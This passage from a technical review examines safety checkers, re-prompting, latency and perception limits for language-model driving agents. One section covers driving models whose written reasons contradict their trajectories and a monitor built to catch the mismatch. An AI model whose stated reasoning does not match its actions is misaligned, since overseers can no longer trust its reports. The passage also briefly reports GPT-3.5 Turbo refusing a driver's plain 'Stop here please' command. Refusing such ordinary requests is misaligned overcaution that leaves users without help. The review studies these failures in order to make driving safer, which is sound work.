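| No checker | 64.1% / 81.3% | 42.4 / 18.0 |
| Ask again with the constraints | 35.6% / 32.8% | 52.2 / 42.4 |
| Take the highest-scoring permitted action | 40.3% / 46.5% | 51.2 / 38.2 |
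| Force a cautious action | 28.7% / 30.2% | 38.2 / 14.6 |

Most of the benefit came from excluding the forbidden actions. According to GPT-4o's grades, taking the best permitted action achieved 84% of the reduction in accidents that asking again did, and according to Qwen-3's, 72%.

Asking the model again still did better on every measure than taking the best permitted action from its earlier ranking, and the margin was larger in Qwen-3's grades than in GPT-4o's. This may be because the second answer takes the hazard into account, whereas the model made the ranking before it had the warning.

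Forced caution had the lowest accident rate, but its scores on the questions were even lower than with no checker. The accident rate hardly penalizes a car that stops too often.

Asking the model again also risks a second forbidden action, whereas a program that picks from the permitted actions always satisfies the constraints. Zhang, Yue and colleagues describe no check of the second answer, but Wang and colleagues put every new choice through the planner.

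### The explanation or the extra attempt

A second answer can be better because the model used information about why the first one failed, or only because it had another try. Researchers raised this issue for planning problems before anyone tested it in driving. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) asked whether prompting a model again gives it knowledge about the problem or only another try.

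*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether asking a model again improves its answers on three kinds of reasoning and planning task. When the models criticized their own answers, the results were often worse than their first guesses. Feedback from a sound verifier, a program that approves only correct answers, improved the results. But the models also did well without criticism if they made many guesses and the verifier picked out a correct one.

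Current models are far more capable, so the poor results for self-criticism may no longer hold. Comparing feedback with plain repetition is still the right test. In driving, *AutoAgent0* comes closest to this comparison. Repeated calls to the model raised its success rate only when they came with feedback, and that feedback also ruled out the rejected kind of maneuver.

GuardAD's result supports the same conclusion. Its driving model always gives its highest-scoring action, and the researchers kept the same settings when they asked again, so repeating the original question should produce the same answer. The improvement must then come from the added text. But that text can explicitly allow only stopping or decelerating, so it may work more as an instruction than as an explanation.

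When there are few options, explaining the rejection to the model adds little. If the checker rejects one lane on a three-lane highway, two remain, and a planner can test both. Feedback is more likely to matter when the car needs a sequence of maneuvers, such as reversing to make room and then passing an obstacle, because there are too many possible sequences to test.

Asking the model again after a rejection is riskier in driving than in a puzzle, because a driving checker sometimes approves a dangerous maneuver. Suppose a checker misses 5% of dangerous proposals, and every maneuver the model proposes in a particular scene is dangerous. If the errors are independent, the checker approves a dangerous maneuver within three attempts in about 14% of such scenes, and within ten attempts in about 40%. Extra attempts can therefore undo part of the checker's protection.

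None of these driving studies isolated the effect of telling the model why its choice was vetoed. A clean experiment would keep the number of attempts and the options the same, and vary only whether the message includes the reason for the veto.

### Lessons stored after a crash

DiLu's kind of reflection, a review after a crash, is slower. It comes too late to correct the maneuver that failed, and each stored lesson normally requires a crash. It therefore suits a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and a car can then use the finished collection of lessons on the road.

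Chen and colleagues argue that DiLu's search for similar text descriptions is imprecise because two descriptions can be nearly identical yet differ in a detail that decides whether a lane change is safe. RESPOND instead describes each scene as a grid of five rows and three columns around the ego vehicle, with each cell rated from 0 (safe) to 3 (critical).

After a collision during a lane change, a program marks that direction as unsafe for the pattern of risk in the grid. It stores the mirror image too, so a crash on the left also produces a rule for the right. After other collisions, GPT-4o receives the moments before and after the crash and suggests a better action, which RESPOND stores with the complete grid. If a broader lesson applies, such as changing lanes when the road ahead is blocked, RESPOND also stores a partial pattern that can match many scenes.

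Chen and colleagues tested RESPOND in highway-env with different parts of the memory:

| System | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESPOND without memory | 70% | 55% | 35% |
| With complete grids only | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| With complete grids and partial patterns | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| DiLu | 70% | 65% | 35% |

The figures are shares of drives without a collision. All are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 drives per setting. Even with so few drives, the improvement from 70% to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance. Partial patterns also helped most in the densest traffic, where an exact match with an earlier scene is less likely.

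The comparison of learning speed is less convincing. Chen and colleagues report that DiLu reached a 70% success rate after about 40 collisions, while RESPOND reached 100% after six. But RESPOND already had a 70% success rate in that setting with no memory. Some of its lead came from the numerical risk values in its prompt, since leaving them out lowered that rate to 50%. DiLu's result also depends heavily on the setup. It succeeded in 93% of drives in another of their comparisons, which had the same number of lanes and traffic density but ten decisions per second.

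SafeDrive (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also combines a language model with measures of risk. Chen and colleagues cite it when discussing agents that learn from failure, and Lin and colleagues list it among systems that use danger measures as a safety check.

After a crash, RESPOND stores GPT-4o's correction with the highest confidence score. If exactly the same grid comes up again in a high-risk scene, the car performs the stored action without consulting the model. Chen and colleagues describe no test of whether that action would have prevented the original crash, so a wrong correction could cause another crash in the same situation.

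*XMind* (2026) simulates what would have happened if the car had acted differently and uses the outcome to decide which action to recommend. When the researchers removed the simulation and let the language model recommend an action from reflection alone, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 78.9%. The difference is in the expected direction but small, since those percentages would fit 75 and 71 successes in 90 drives.

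Reflection after failures added almost nothing in a stronger system. *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small language model, gave it a memory of about 10,200 examples from larger models, and ran it through 318 practice scenarios. After a collision or an unexplained stall, DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, analyzed the decision and added a corrected example to the memory.

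The researchers tested the result on a difficult and a random set of scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, each with recorded traffic and with traffic that reacts to the car. The corrections raised success rates by 0 to 0.7 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 272 difficult scenarios and 261 random ones, which means the corrections added one, two, zero and one successes in the four tests.

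Yao and colleagues' system succeeded in 89% to 97% of scenarios without the corrections, so they had little room to improve it. The corrections were also few compared with the thousands of examples already in memory. RESPOND started with an empty memory and a much lower success rate, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

### How long a second answer takes

Asking again is useful only if the new answer arrives before the car has to act. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, timed four models in a system that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle commands. The task differs from choosing a maneuver in traffic, but the times are similar to those in driving studies:

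| System | Model | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, including the planner | 1.7 s |
| *Drive Like a Human*, in the same test | GPT model with step-by-step reasoning | 55.5 s |
| SanDRA | GPT-4o | 5.56 s |
| SanDRA | Small local Qwen3 model | 0.67 s |
| SanDRA's safety check | None | 0.033 s |
| LUNA-AD | Fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B | 0.19 s |
| Voice commands | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s |
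| Voice commands | GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s |
| Voice commands | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s |
| Voice commands | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, model only | 17.5 s |

Lin and colleagues call their local model Qwen3-8B when describing its training but Qwen3-0.8B in the timing results.

The average response time of 1.7 seconds probably understates how long a second answer takes. Wang and colleagues run the planner at every control step but call GPT-4 only at every fifth, so the average may include steps without a call. The standard deviation is 2.7 seconds. Both figures would result if steps with a call took about 7.1 seconds and steps without one took 0.35 seconds. In that case, asking again after a veto would take about seven seconds.

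GuardAD's average time also understates the delay after a violation. With DriveLM, the average rose only from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds because the system asks again only when it finds a violation. In those cases the driving model must answer twice, which takes about 2.7 seconds, plus the time GPT-4o needs to write the added prompt.

The slowest answers matter more than the average, since a single late answer can cause a crash. Feakins and colleagues recorded maximum times of 4.5 seconds for GPT-5.2 and 5.2 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 103 seconds. Each model received thirty commands, which is too few to reveal the rarest delays. In one case, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only that it could not assist with that request.

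Suppose a car is traveling at 25 meters per second toward a stationary queue 100 meters ahead. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, it needs 52 meters to stop, so it has 48 meters, or 1.9 seconds, before the fallback must begin. SanDRA's local model could answer at most twice in that time, including the checks, and GPT-4o could not answer even once. If a ranked list of proposals were already available, the program could check three of them in about a tenth of a second.

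A late answer is also based on traffic that has since changed. SanDRA's set-based check covers the next 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the time GPT-4o takes to answer. In the simulated highway tests, SanDRA made a decision every fifth of a second. At that rate, a real car would have been due for 27 more decisions before the first answer arrived. The checker needs to test the new proposal against current traffic, and the reason for the original rejection may no longer apply.

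Yao and colleagues reduce the delay by separating the decision from its explanation. Their small model assigns a probability to each of 12 actions in 0.19 seconds without writing text. A planner then prepares a trajectory for every action with a probability of at least 10%, which gives the car a ranked set of alternatives with little overhead. A written explanation takes about 16.5 seconds, so the system produces one only after a possible failure and makes its next decision without waiting for it.

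Once the fallback has stopped the car, there is more time to ask the model again. At a blocked road, waiting a few seconds for its answer may be acceptable if nobody is approaching from behind, and this is also where a new idea from the model is most useful. In moving traffic, the car has to rely on alternatives prepared before the checker rejects the maneuver.

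## What the checker cannot catch

A fallback or a ranked list of alternatives helps only if the checker recognizes that the first maneuver is dangerous. The most detailed count of what gets past a checker comes from GuardAD, the rule checker for models that drive from camera images. Zhang and colleagues took the VRU-Accident videos, with DriveLM as the driving model, and sorted the remaining failures into four types. They did the same for DriveLM without a checker and with SafeAuto, the older checker built on traffic rules:

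| Type of failure | No checker | SafeAuto | GuardAD | Change with GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rule broken | 1,395 | 617 | 369 | −74% |
| Sudden movement by another road user | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 | −66% |
| Ego vehicle's own unsafe decision | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 | −19% |
| Other | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 | −30% |

GuardAD reduced failures most where it had rules to apply, cutting those in the first two rows by about two-thirds or more. The third row contains unsafe decisions that broke no explicit rule and were not provoked by a sudden event, and most of those failures remained. "Other" includes cases in which the checker misread the scene, the instruction was ambiguous, or a program misread the model's answer. The last two rows make up 77% of the failures with GuardAD, compared with 58% without a checker.

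SafeAuto more than halved the rule violations but slightly increased the counts in the last two rows. The increase may come from how failures are sorted. Each failure has only one type, and rule violations take priority, so a case that no longer breaks a rule but still ends in an accident moves to another row.

The table's counts evidently pool ten runs over the same 1,000 videos and rely on GPT-4o's grades, since the failures without a checker add up to 6,413 and GPT-4o graded DriveLM's accident rate at 64.13%. The drop of 247 in the ego vehicle's own decision errors amounts to about 25 videos per run. Another set of videos could easily give a different figure for that row, whereas the first two rows fell by roughly 100 and 90 videos per run.

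Deliberate attacks on the driving model raised its accident rate even with GuardAD running, from 36% to more than 50%.

### A wrong picture of the scene

Every check starts from a description of the scene. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the reachable set will include the spot where the pedestrian is standing, and no rule about pedestrians will apply. The checker cannot detect the omission from its own calculation. If the detector reports an object that isn't there, the car brakes for it.

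Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the same scene data to prompt the model and to check its choice. If that data omitted a pedestrian on a real road, the model would have no reason to slow down for them, and the checker would not have grounds to reject its choice. This could not happen in their highway tests because the simulator supplied exact data.

If the model and the checker rely on the same detector, and it misses one pedestrian in 20, neither can protect that pedestrian. Adding a second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 20 independently, both miss only one pedestrian in 400. The rate for real detectors is somewhere in between, because darkness, rain and parked vans cause trouble for both.

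*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of having a vision-language model supply the checker's facts. A conventional neural network proposes paths. The vision-language model, which has 8 billion parameters and is fine-tuned for driving, writes a fact sheet about traffic lights, stop lines, free distance, lanes and other road users. A program then removes any path that contradicts the sheet, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light.

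When the model misses something, the checker has no fact to enforce and allows the path. On 800 real scenes, the model missed about a third of the red lights and described the way as clear in one out of five scenes where the car had to stop. It found 87% of the road users within 20 meters.

The model also often stated false facts. When it reported a red light in a real scene, it was wrong 23% of the time. The program changed the path in 1,221 frames of navhard, a difficult test set, but in the simulator, the removed path conflicted with the stated fact in only 40% of those frames.

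The check still raised the average driving score on navhard from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. As a control, Jain and colleagues also changed the paths in the same frames without consulting any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, a difference that could be due to chance. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the score reached 45.6, which was 3.6 points above the corresponding control and unlikely to be due to chance. Correct facts appear to help, but the benefit of the model's own facts remains unproven.

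A checker that depends on the model's perception is also weakest in unusual scenes, which are the main reason for putting a language model in a car. After further training, the model's estimate of the free distance was within two meters of the true value in about nine out of ten groups of common scenes, but in only about half of the groups of rare ones.

The best available safeguard against perception errors is a detector independent of the driving model, such as the one that *AutoAgent0* adds and compares with laser measurements. Better detection would not prevent every collision, since AutoAgent0 still had some when the simulator supplied perfect scene data.

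### Other drivers who do something else

A forecast can be wrong even when the information about the current scene is correct, for example when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly. SanDRA had collisions when it used most-likely predictions but none when it used set-based predictions.

The assumption can also be hidden in the fallback. Wang and colleagues' fallback brakes for the car in front and ignores the one behind. They suggest that a more cautious version could take the car behind into account. But if the car in front stops suddenly while another follows closely, braking harder lowers the risk of hitting the first and raises the risk of being hit by the second. A program required to avoid both collisions may find no solution, and would then need some way to decide which one to avoid.

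Set-based predictions are the best way to handle uncertain forecasts, but they usually assume that other drivers obey the law. Lin and colleagues define "legal safety" to mean that the ego vehicle cannot cause a traffic rule violation, so a car that is legally safe can still be hit by another driver.

In a hypothetical example, the ego vehicle is driving through a green light at 12 meters per second while a car on the cross street approaches its red light at 15 meters per second. If that car can brake at 8 meters per second squared, it needs about 14 meters to stop. Until it is that close to the ego vehicle's path, a prediction that assumes drivers obey the law will show it stopping in time.

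The other car passes the 14-meter point without braking and will reach the crossing point in a little over 0.9 seconds. The ego vehicle is 8 meters from the crossing point but needs 12 meters to stop when braking at 6 meters per second squared. If it keeps going, its rear end will take about 1.2 seconds to clear the other car's path. The two cars collide, even though the ego vehicle broke no rule and the checker applied its assumptions correctly at every step.

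Dropping the assumption would prevent this crash, but the checker would then have to treat every car near a red light as one that might run it, and the ego vehicle could hardly ever cross a busy intersection. Engineers have to limit what the checker assumes other drivers might do, and choosing that limit requires a judgment about acceptable risk that a formal proof can't provide.

### When every maneuver is unsafe

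A checker can reject every bad maneuver and still have no good one to approve. Lin and colleagues report that even with traffic rules in the check and frequent emergency braking, the fallback could fail because the car already had no safe action left. This happened in one drive that used most-likely predictions.

Another driver can create such a situation in an instant. For example, a car might cut in five meters ahead of the ego vehicle while both are traveling at 25 meters per second, with traffic in the lanes on either side. If the other car then brakes at 8 meters per second squared, and the ego vehicle reacts after 0.4 seconds and brakes at 6, they collide about 1.4 seconds after the other car starts braking. The closing speed at impact is roughly 5 meters per second.

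When a collision is unavoidable, a checker that only accepts or rejects will reject every proposal, from full braking to full acceleration, even though hitting the car ahead at 5 meters per second is far better than hitting it at 15. Braking is usually the right fallback, but the check doesn't help choose it. A program that scored the severity of each predicted collision could rank the options, but the fallbacks in these driving systems all simply brake.

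Avoiding such states is better, and Alshiekh and colleagues' shield and SanDRA's full design are meant to do that. But both assume limits on how other road users behave, and a driver who cuts in illegally may exceed them.

### Dangers that no rule names

A rule can refer only to things engineers have written a predicate for. If a ladder is sliding off the roof of the van ahead, GuardAD's predicates can describe a vehicle in front and whether it is approaching, but apparently not the ladder. The checker would then approve a decision to stay close behind the van. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their fact sheet, where a hazard outside the predefined list cannot affect which path the car takes.

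This gap probably accounts for part of GuardAD's remaining decision errors. Zhang and colleagues say that their predicates and rules don't fully cover the ego vehicle's own mistakes, and they list new predicates as future work.

Geometric checks have a partial advantage here because they work without identifying the obstacle. If the detector marks a patch of road as occupied, a reachable set excludes that patch, whether the object is a ladder, a sofa or a cow. But these checks don't account for the risk that a ladder on a vehicle's roof will fall. They also miss hazards and instructions that don't appear as occupied space in the scene data, such as ice on the road or a police officer's signal to stop.

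In *Beyond Retrieval Relevance*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to cover more dangers by letting rules build on each other. Their system converts the detector's output into simple facts about positions, speeds and lanes. A reasoning program applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. The final conclusions have the form "this road user poses a risk to that one".

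For example, one rule in such a chain might infer from the positions of a bus and the ego vehicle that the bus hides a crosswalk. A second rule might infer from the hidden crosswalk and the ego vehicle's approach that the bus poses a risk to the ego vehicle. Neither rule has to cover the whole situation, and other rules can reuse the first conclusion. Liu and colleagues' rules cover hidden areas, vehicles that cut in, right of way, and combinations of several risks.

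The conclusions go to a vision-language model as text, and the model's decision guides a trajectory planner. On 387 test scenes, the system's planning score was 1.30 points higher with these conclusions than with rules that a search had merely found relevant to the scene, and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 2.76 points higher.

The gains are modest, and the system can inform the model's decision but cannot veto it. It also has the two earlier problems in milder form. A chain breaks if the detector misses the crosswalk, because a rule applies only when the facts positively support every condition. The rules can be combined in new ways, but engineers build them from a fixed vocabulary.

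### Safe maneuvers that get the car nowhere

A car that stops forever passes most safety checks, as does one that takes a wrong turn on an empty road. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated route on which GuardAD prevented a mistaken right turn that would have led to a collision. With no one in the way, the turn would still have been wrong, but it would have passed a check for collisions and traffic violations.

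*AutoAgent0*'s comparison with other safety systems includes two that could slow the car but not steer it. Both lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate, though they would count as improvements by driving score alone, which combines distance covered with penalties for infractions. Safe-distance rules lowered the success rate to 55.6% but raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5. An MPC planner that could adjust the speed along the network's path lowered the success rate to 48.8% and raised the driving score to 67.7.

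A checker can treat a lack of progress as a failure in its own right. AutoAgent0 does this by adding route consistency and long blockages to its conditions for accepting a trajectory. In one scene, the MPC planner braked for an obstacle and stayed stopped until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 detected the stall and passed on the left. In another, roadworks stopped SparseDriveV2 after 47.9% of its route, but AutoAgent0 found a way around them.

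An alarm that always forces the car to move would be dangerous. On a route with a wall painted to look like a road, the right response was to wait until the wall was gone and then continue. Whether the car should wait depends on whether the obstacle will clear, and using a language model to judge that from context may work better than using a fixed time limit.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra at first misjudged the movement of a vehicle blocking the road. It braked and waited, detected that the vehicle was still there, and then passed it on the right. Waiting took time but left the car far enough away for the model to correct its mistake.

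In scenes with little room to steer around an obstacle, AutoAgent0 often avoided the collision but then stayed stopped because it had no permitted way past. Its designers describe this as the main unsolved case. A larger library of maneuvers might help, although some gaps are too narrow to drive through.

### Reasons that do not match the maneuver

A language model that chooses a maneuver usually writes down its reasons. The checker tests only the maneuver, so a maneuver can pass even if the stated reason for it is false.

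*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes designs in which the model computes both a text and a trajectory from the same visual features. The trajectory doesn't depend on the text, which serves more to describe the maneuver than to choose it. These designs are practical because writing out long reasons is too slow for driving.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes two failures that look the same from outside. Either the hazard is absent from the model's internal representation, or it is present but doesn't influence the trajectory. It cites earlier work in which driving models barely changed their plans when the images were badly corrupted, but reacted strongly to changes in the car's reported speed. A model like that could write "pedestrian ahead" without changing its plan.

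Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) report the most useful measurements in *Drive the Thoughts*. They collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model by NVIDIA, and judged them by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there. Only 16 of the 42 explanations that involved a lane change were reliable, compared with 61 of the 75 for keeping the lane.

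In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable explanations, the trajectory did not carry out the stated maneuver. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, though most mismatches were harmless.

Yu and colleagues then built a monitor that looks for mismatches between the explanation and the trajectory while the car drives. A language model rates how well the two agree on a scale from 1 to 5. The first version received only the car's coordinates and often confused a curve in the road with a sideways maneuver. In one case, the explanation was to move slightly left because of a trash bin, and the car did so, going from 0.96 meters right of the lane's center to 0.54 meters left of it. But the road curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's original heading, which looks like a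 contradiction from the coordinates alone.

Adding the car's position relative to the lane fixed many of these errors. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor detected 21 of the 26 mismatches, up from 18, and its false alarms fell from 15 to 4. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple monitor based on a two-second following distance flagged four of the unsafe trajectories and 33 of the safe ones.

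The two unsafe trajectories that the monitor missed matched their explanations. A model can plan something dangerous and describe it accurately, so this monitor can supplement a safety checker but can't replace one. The researchers also removed the unreliable explanations by hand before testing the monitor. In a moving car, a program would have to do this filtering, and it would have had to remove a third of the explanations in this collection.

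A mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its choice is usually harmless when the maneuver is chosen, because the maneuver still has to pass the checker's rules. It matters more in systems like DiLu, which correct the reasoning after a crash. If the faulty reasoning had little influence on the choice, correcting it may not change the next choice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which editing a language model's written reasoning often left its answer unchanged.

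Driving models differ in whether their stated reasoning affects their actions. According to Yu and colleagues, the VLADriveBench benchmark showed this effect in Alpamayo 1.5 but not in ORION. Testing for it requires an intervention. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) edits the reasoning text and checks whether the trajectory changes. It also takes an object that the model gave as a reason, removes it from the image, and has the model generate both the text and the trajectory again.

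Training can bring a model's stated reasons closer to its actions, but training for better driving doesn't do so reliably. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a model trained on example drives scored only 27.7% for overall consistency between the two. The versions with the most accurate trajectories were among the most likely to give justifications that contradicted their actions. A version trained with a learned critic, a second model that scores this consistency, did best overall but lost about 5% in trajectory accuracy.

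Jain and colleagues make the program's intervention depend on a stated fact. When their check removes a path, it reports the fact and the rule that the path broke, so a person can compare them with the scene. The fact may be wrong, but the reason for the change is certain. When they instead gave the same facts to two learned components as additional input, driving did not improve, and nobody could tell which fact had influenced a decision.

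### How little a clean record proves

Several of the checked systems finished their tests without a single collision. If a system's true collision rate is $p$ per drive, the chance that it completes $n$ independent drives without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a record at least one time in 20 is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Applied to the tests of Wang and of Lin, the formula gives these limits:

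| Test without collisions | Independent drives | Highest compatible collision rate per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, lane choice | 5 | 45% |
| Wang and colleagues, lane change in stages | 17 | 16% |
| SanDRA, one traffic setting, if all drives count | 30 | 10% |
| The same, if only different starting situations count | 10 | 26% |
| SanDRA, all three settings, if all drives count | 90 | 3% |

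These are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower. The tests just can't show it.

SanDRA appears twice for the same setting because its 30 drives reused ten starting situations. GPT-4o can answer differently each time, so the repeated drives add some information, but less than new situations would. The appropriate limit for one setting is between 10% and 26%.

Each SanDRA drive lasted six seconds, so a collision rate of 3% per drive would mean a collision about every three minutes. To bring the upper limit on that rate below 1% per drive, a system would need 299 independent drives without a collision, which is only about half an hour of driving.

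Comparisons between systems are more reliable. SanDRA and DiLu drove from the same starting situations, so neither could have had easier traffic by luck. The results are good evidence that SanDRA with set-based predictions is safer than DiLu in that simulator, but not that SanDRA is safe.

### Traffic that follows the rules

The other cars in highway-env always follow their formulas, so none of them drives as if drunk or distracted. If a proof assumes that other cars behave in an orderly way, a test in highway-env satisfies that assumption and can't show how often it fails on a real road. In recordings of real traffic, many drivers break the rules.

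Tests on simulated images can also overstate how well a checker works. Jain and colleagues' vision-language model detected 89% of red lights in computer-generated images but only 65% in real ones. It described a required stop as clear in 11% of the generated scenes and 20% of the real ones. The two sets contained different scenes, so image quality may not explain the whole gap, but a team that tested only in simulation would have overestimated the model.

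Harder simulations are an improvement. On Fail2Drive, where every ordinary route has a twin with an unusual hazard, the performance of seven driving models dropped by an average of 16.3% on the unusual routes. SparseDriveV2's success rate was 74.0% on the ordinary routes and 52.7% on the unusual ones. Wrapping SparseDriveV2 in AutoAgent0 raised the rates to 85.7% and 81.0%, which removed most of the difference. But the success rate didn't change in one of the benchmark's four groups of scenarios.

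Fail2Drive contains only hazards that someone thought of and programmed. The accident videos used to test GuardAD come from real roads and include hazards that no benchmark designer would have invented. But they contain no uneventful driving, so GuardAD's accident rate on them can't be converted into a rate for ordinary traffic.
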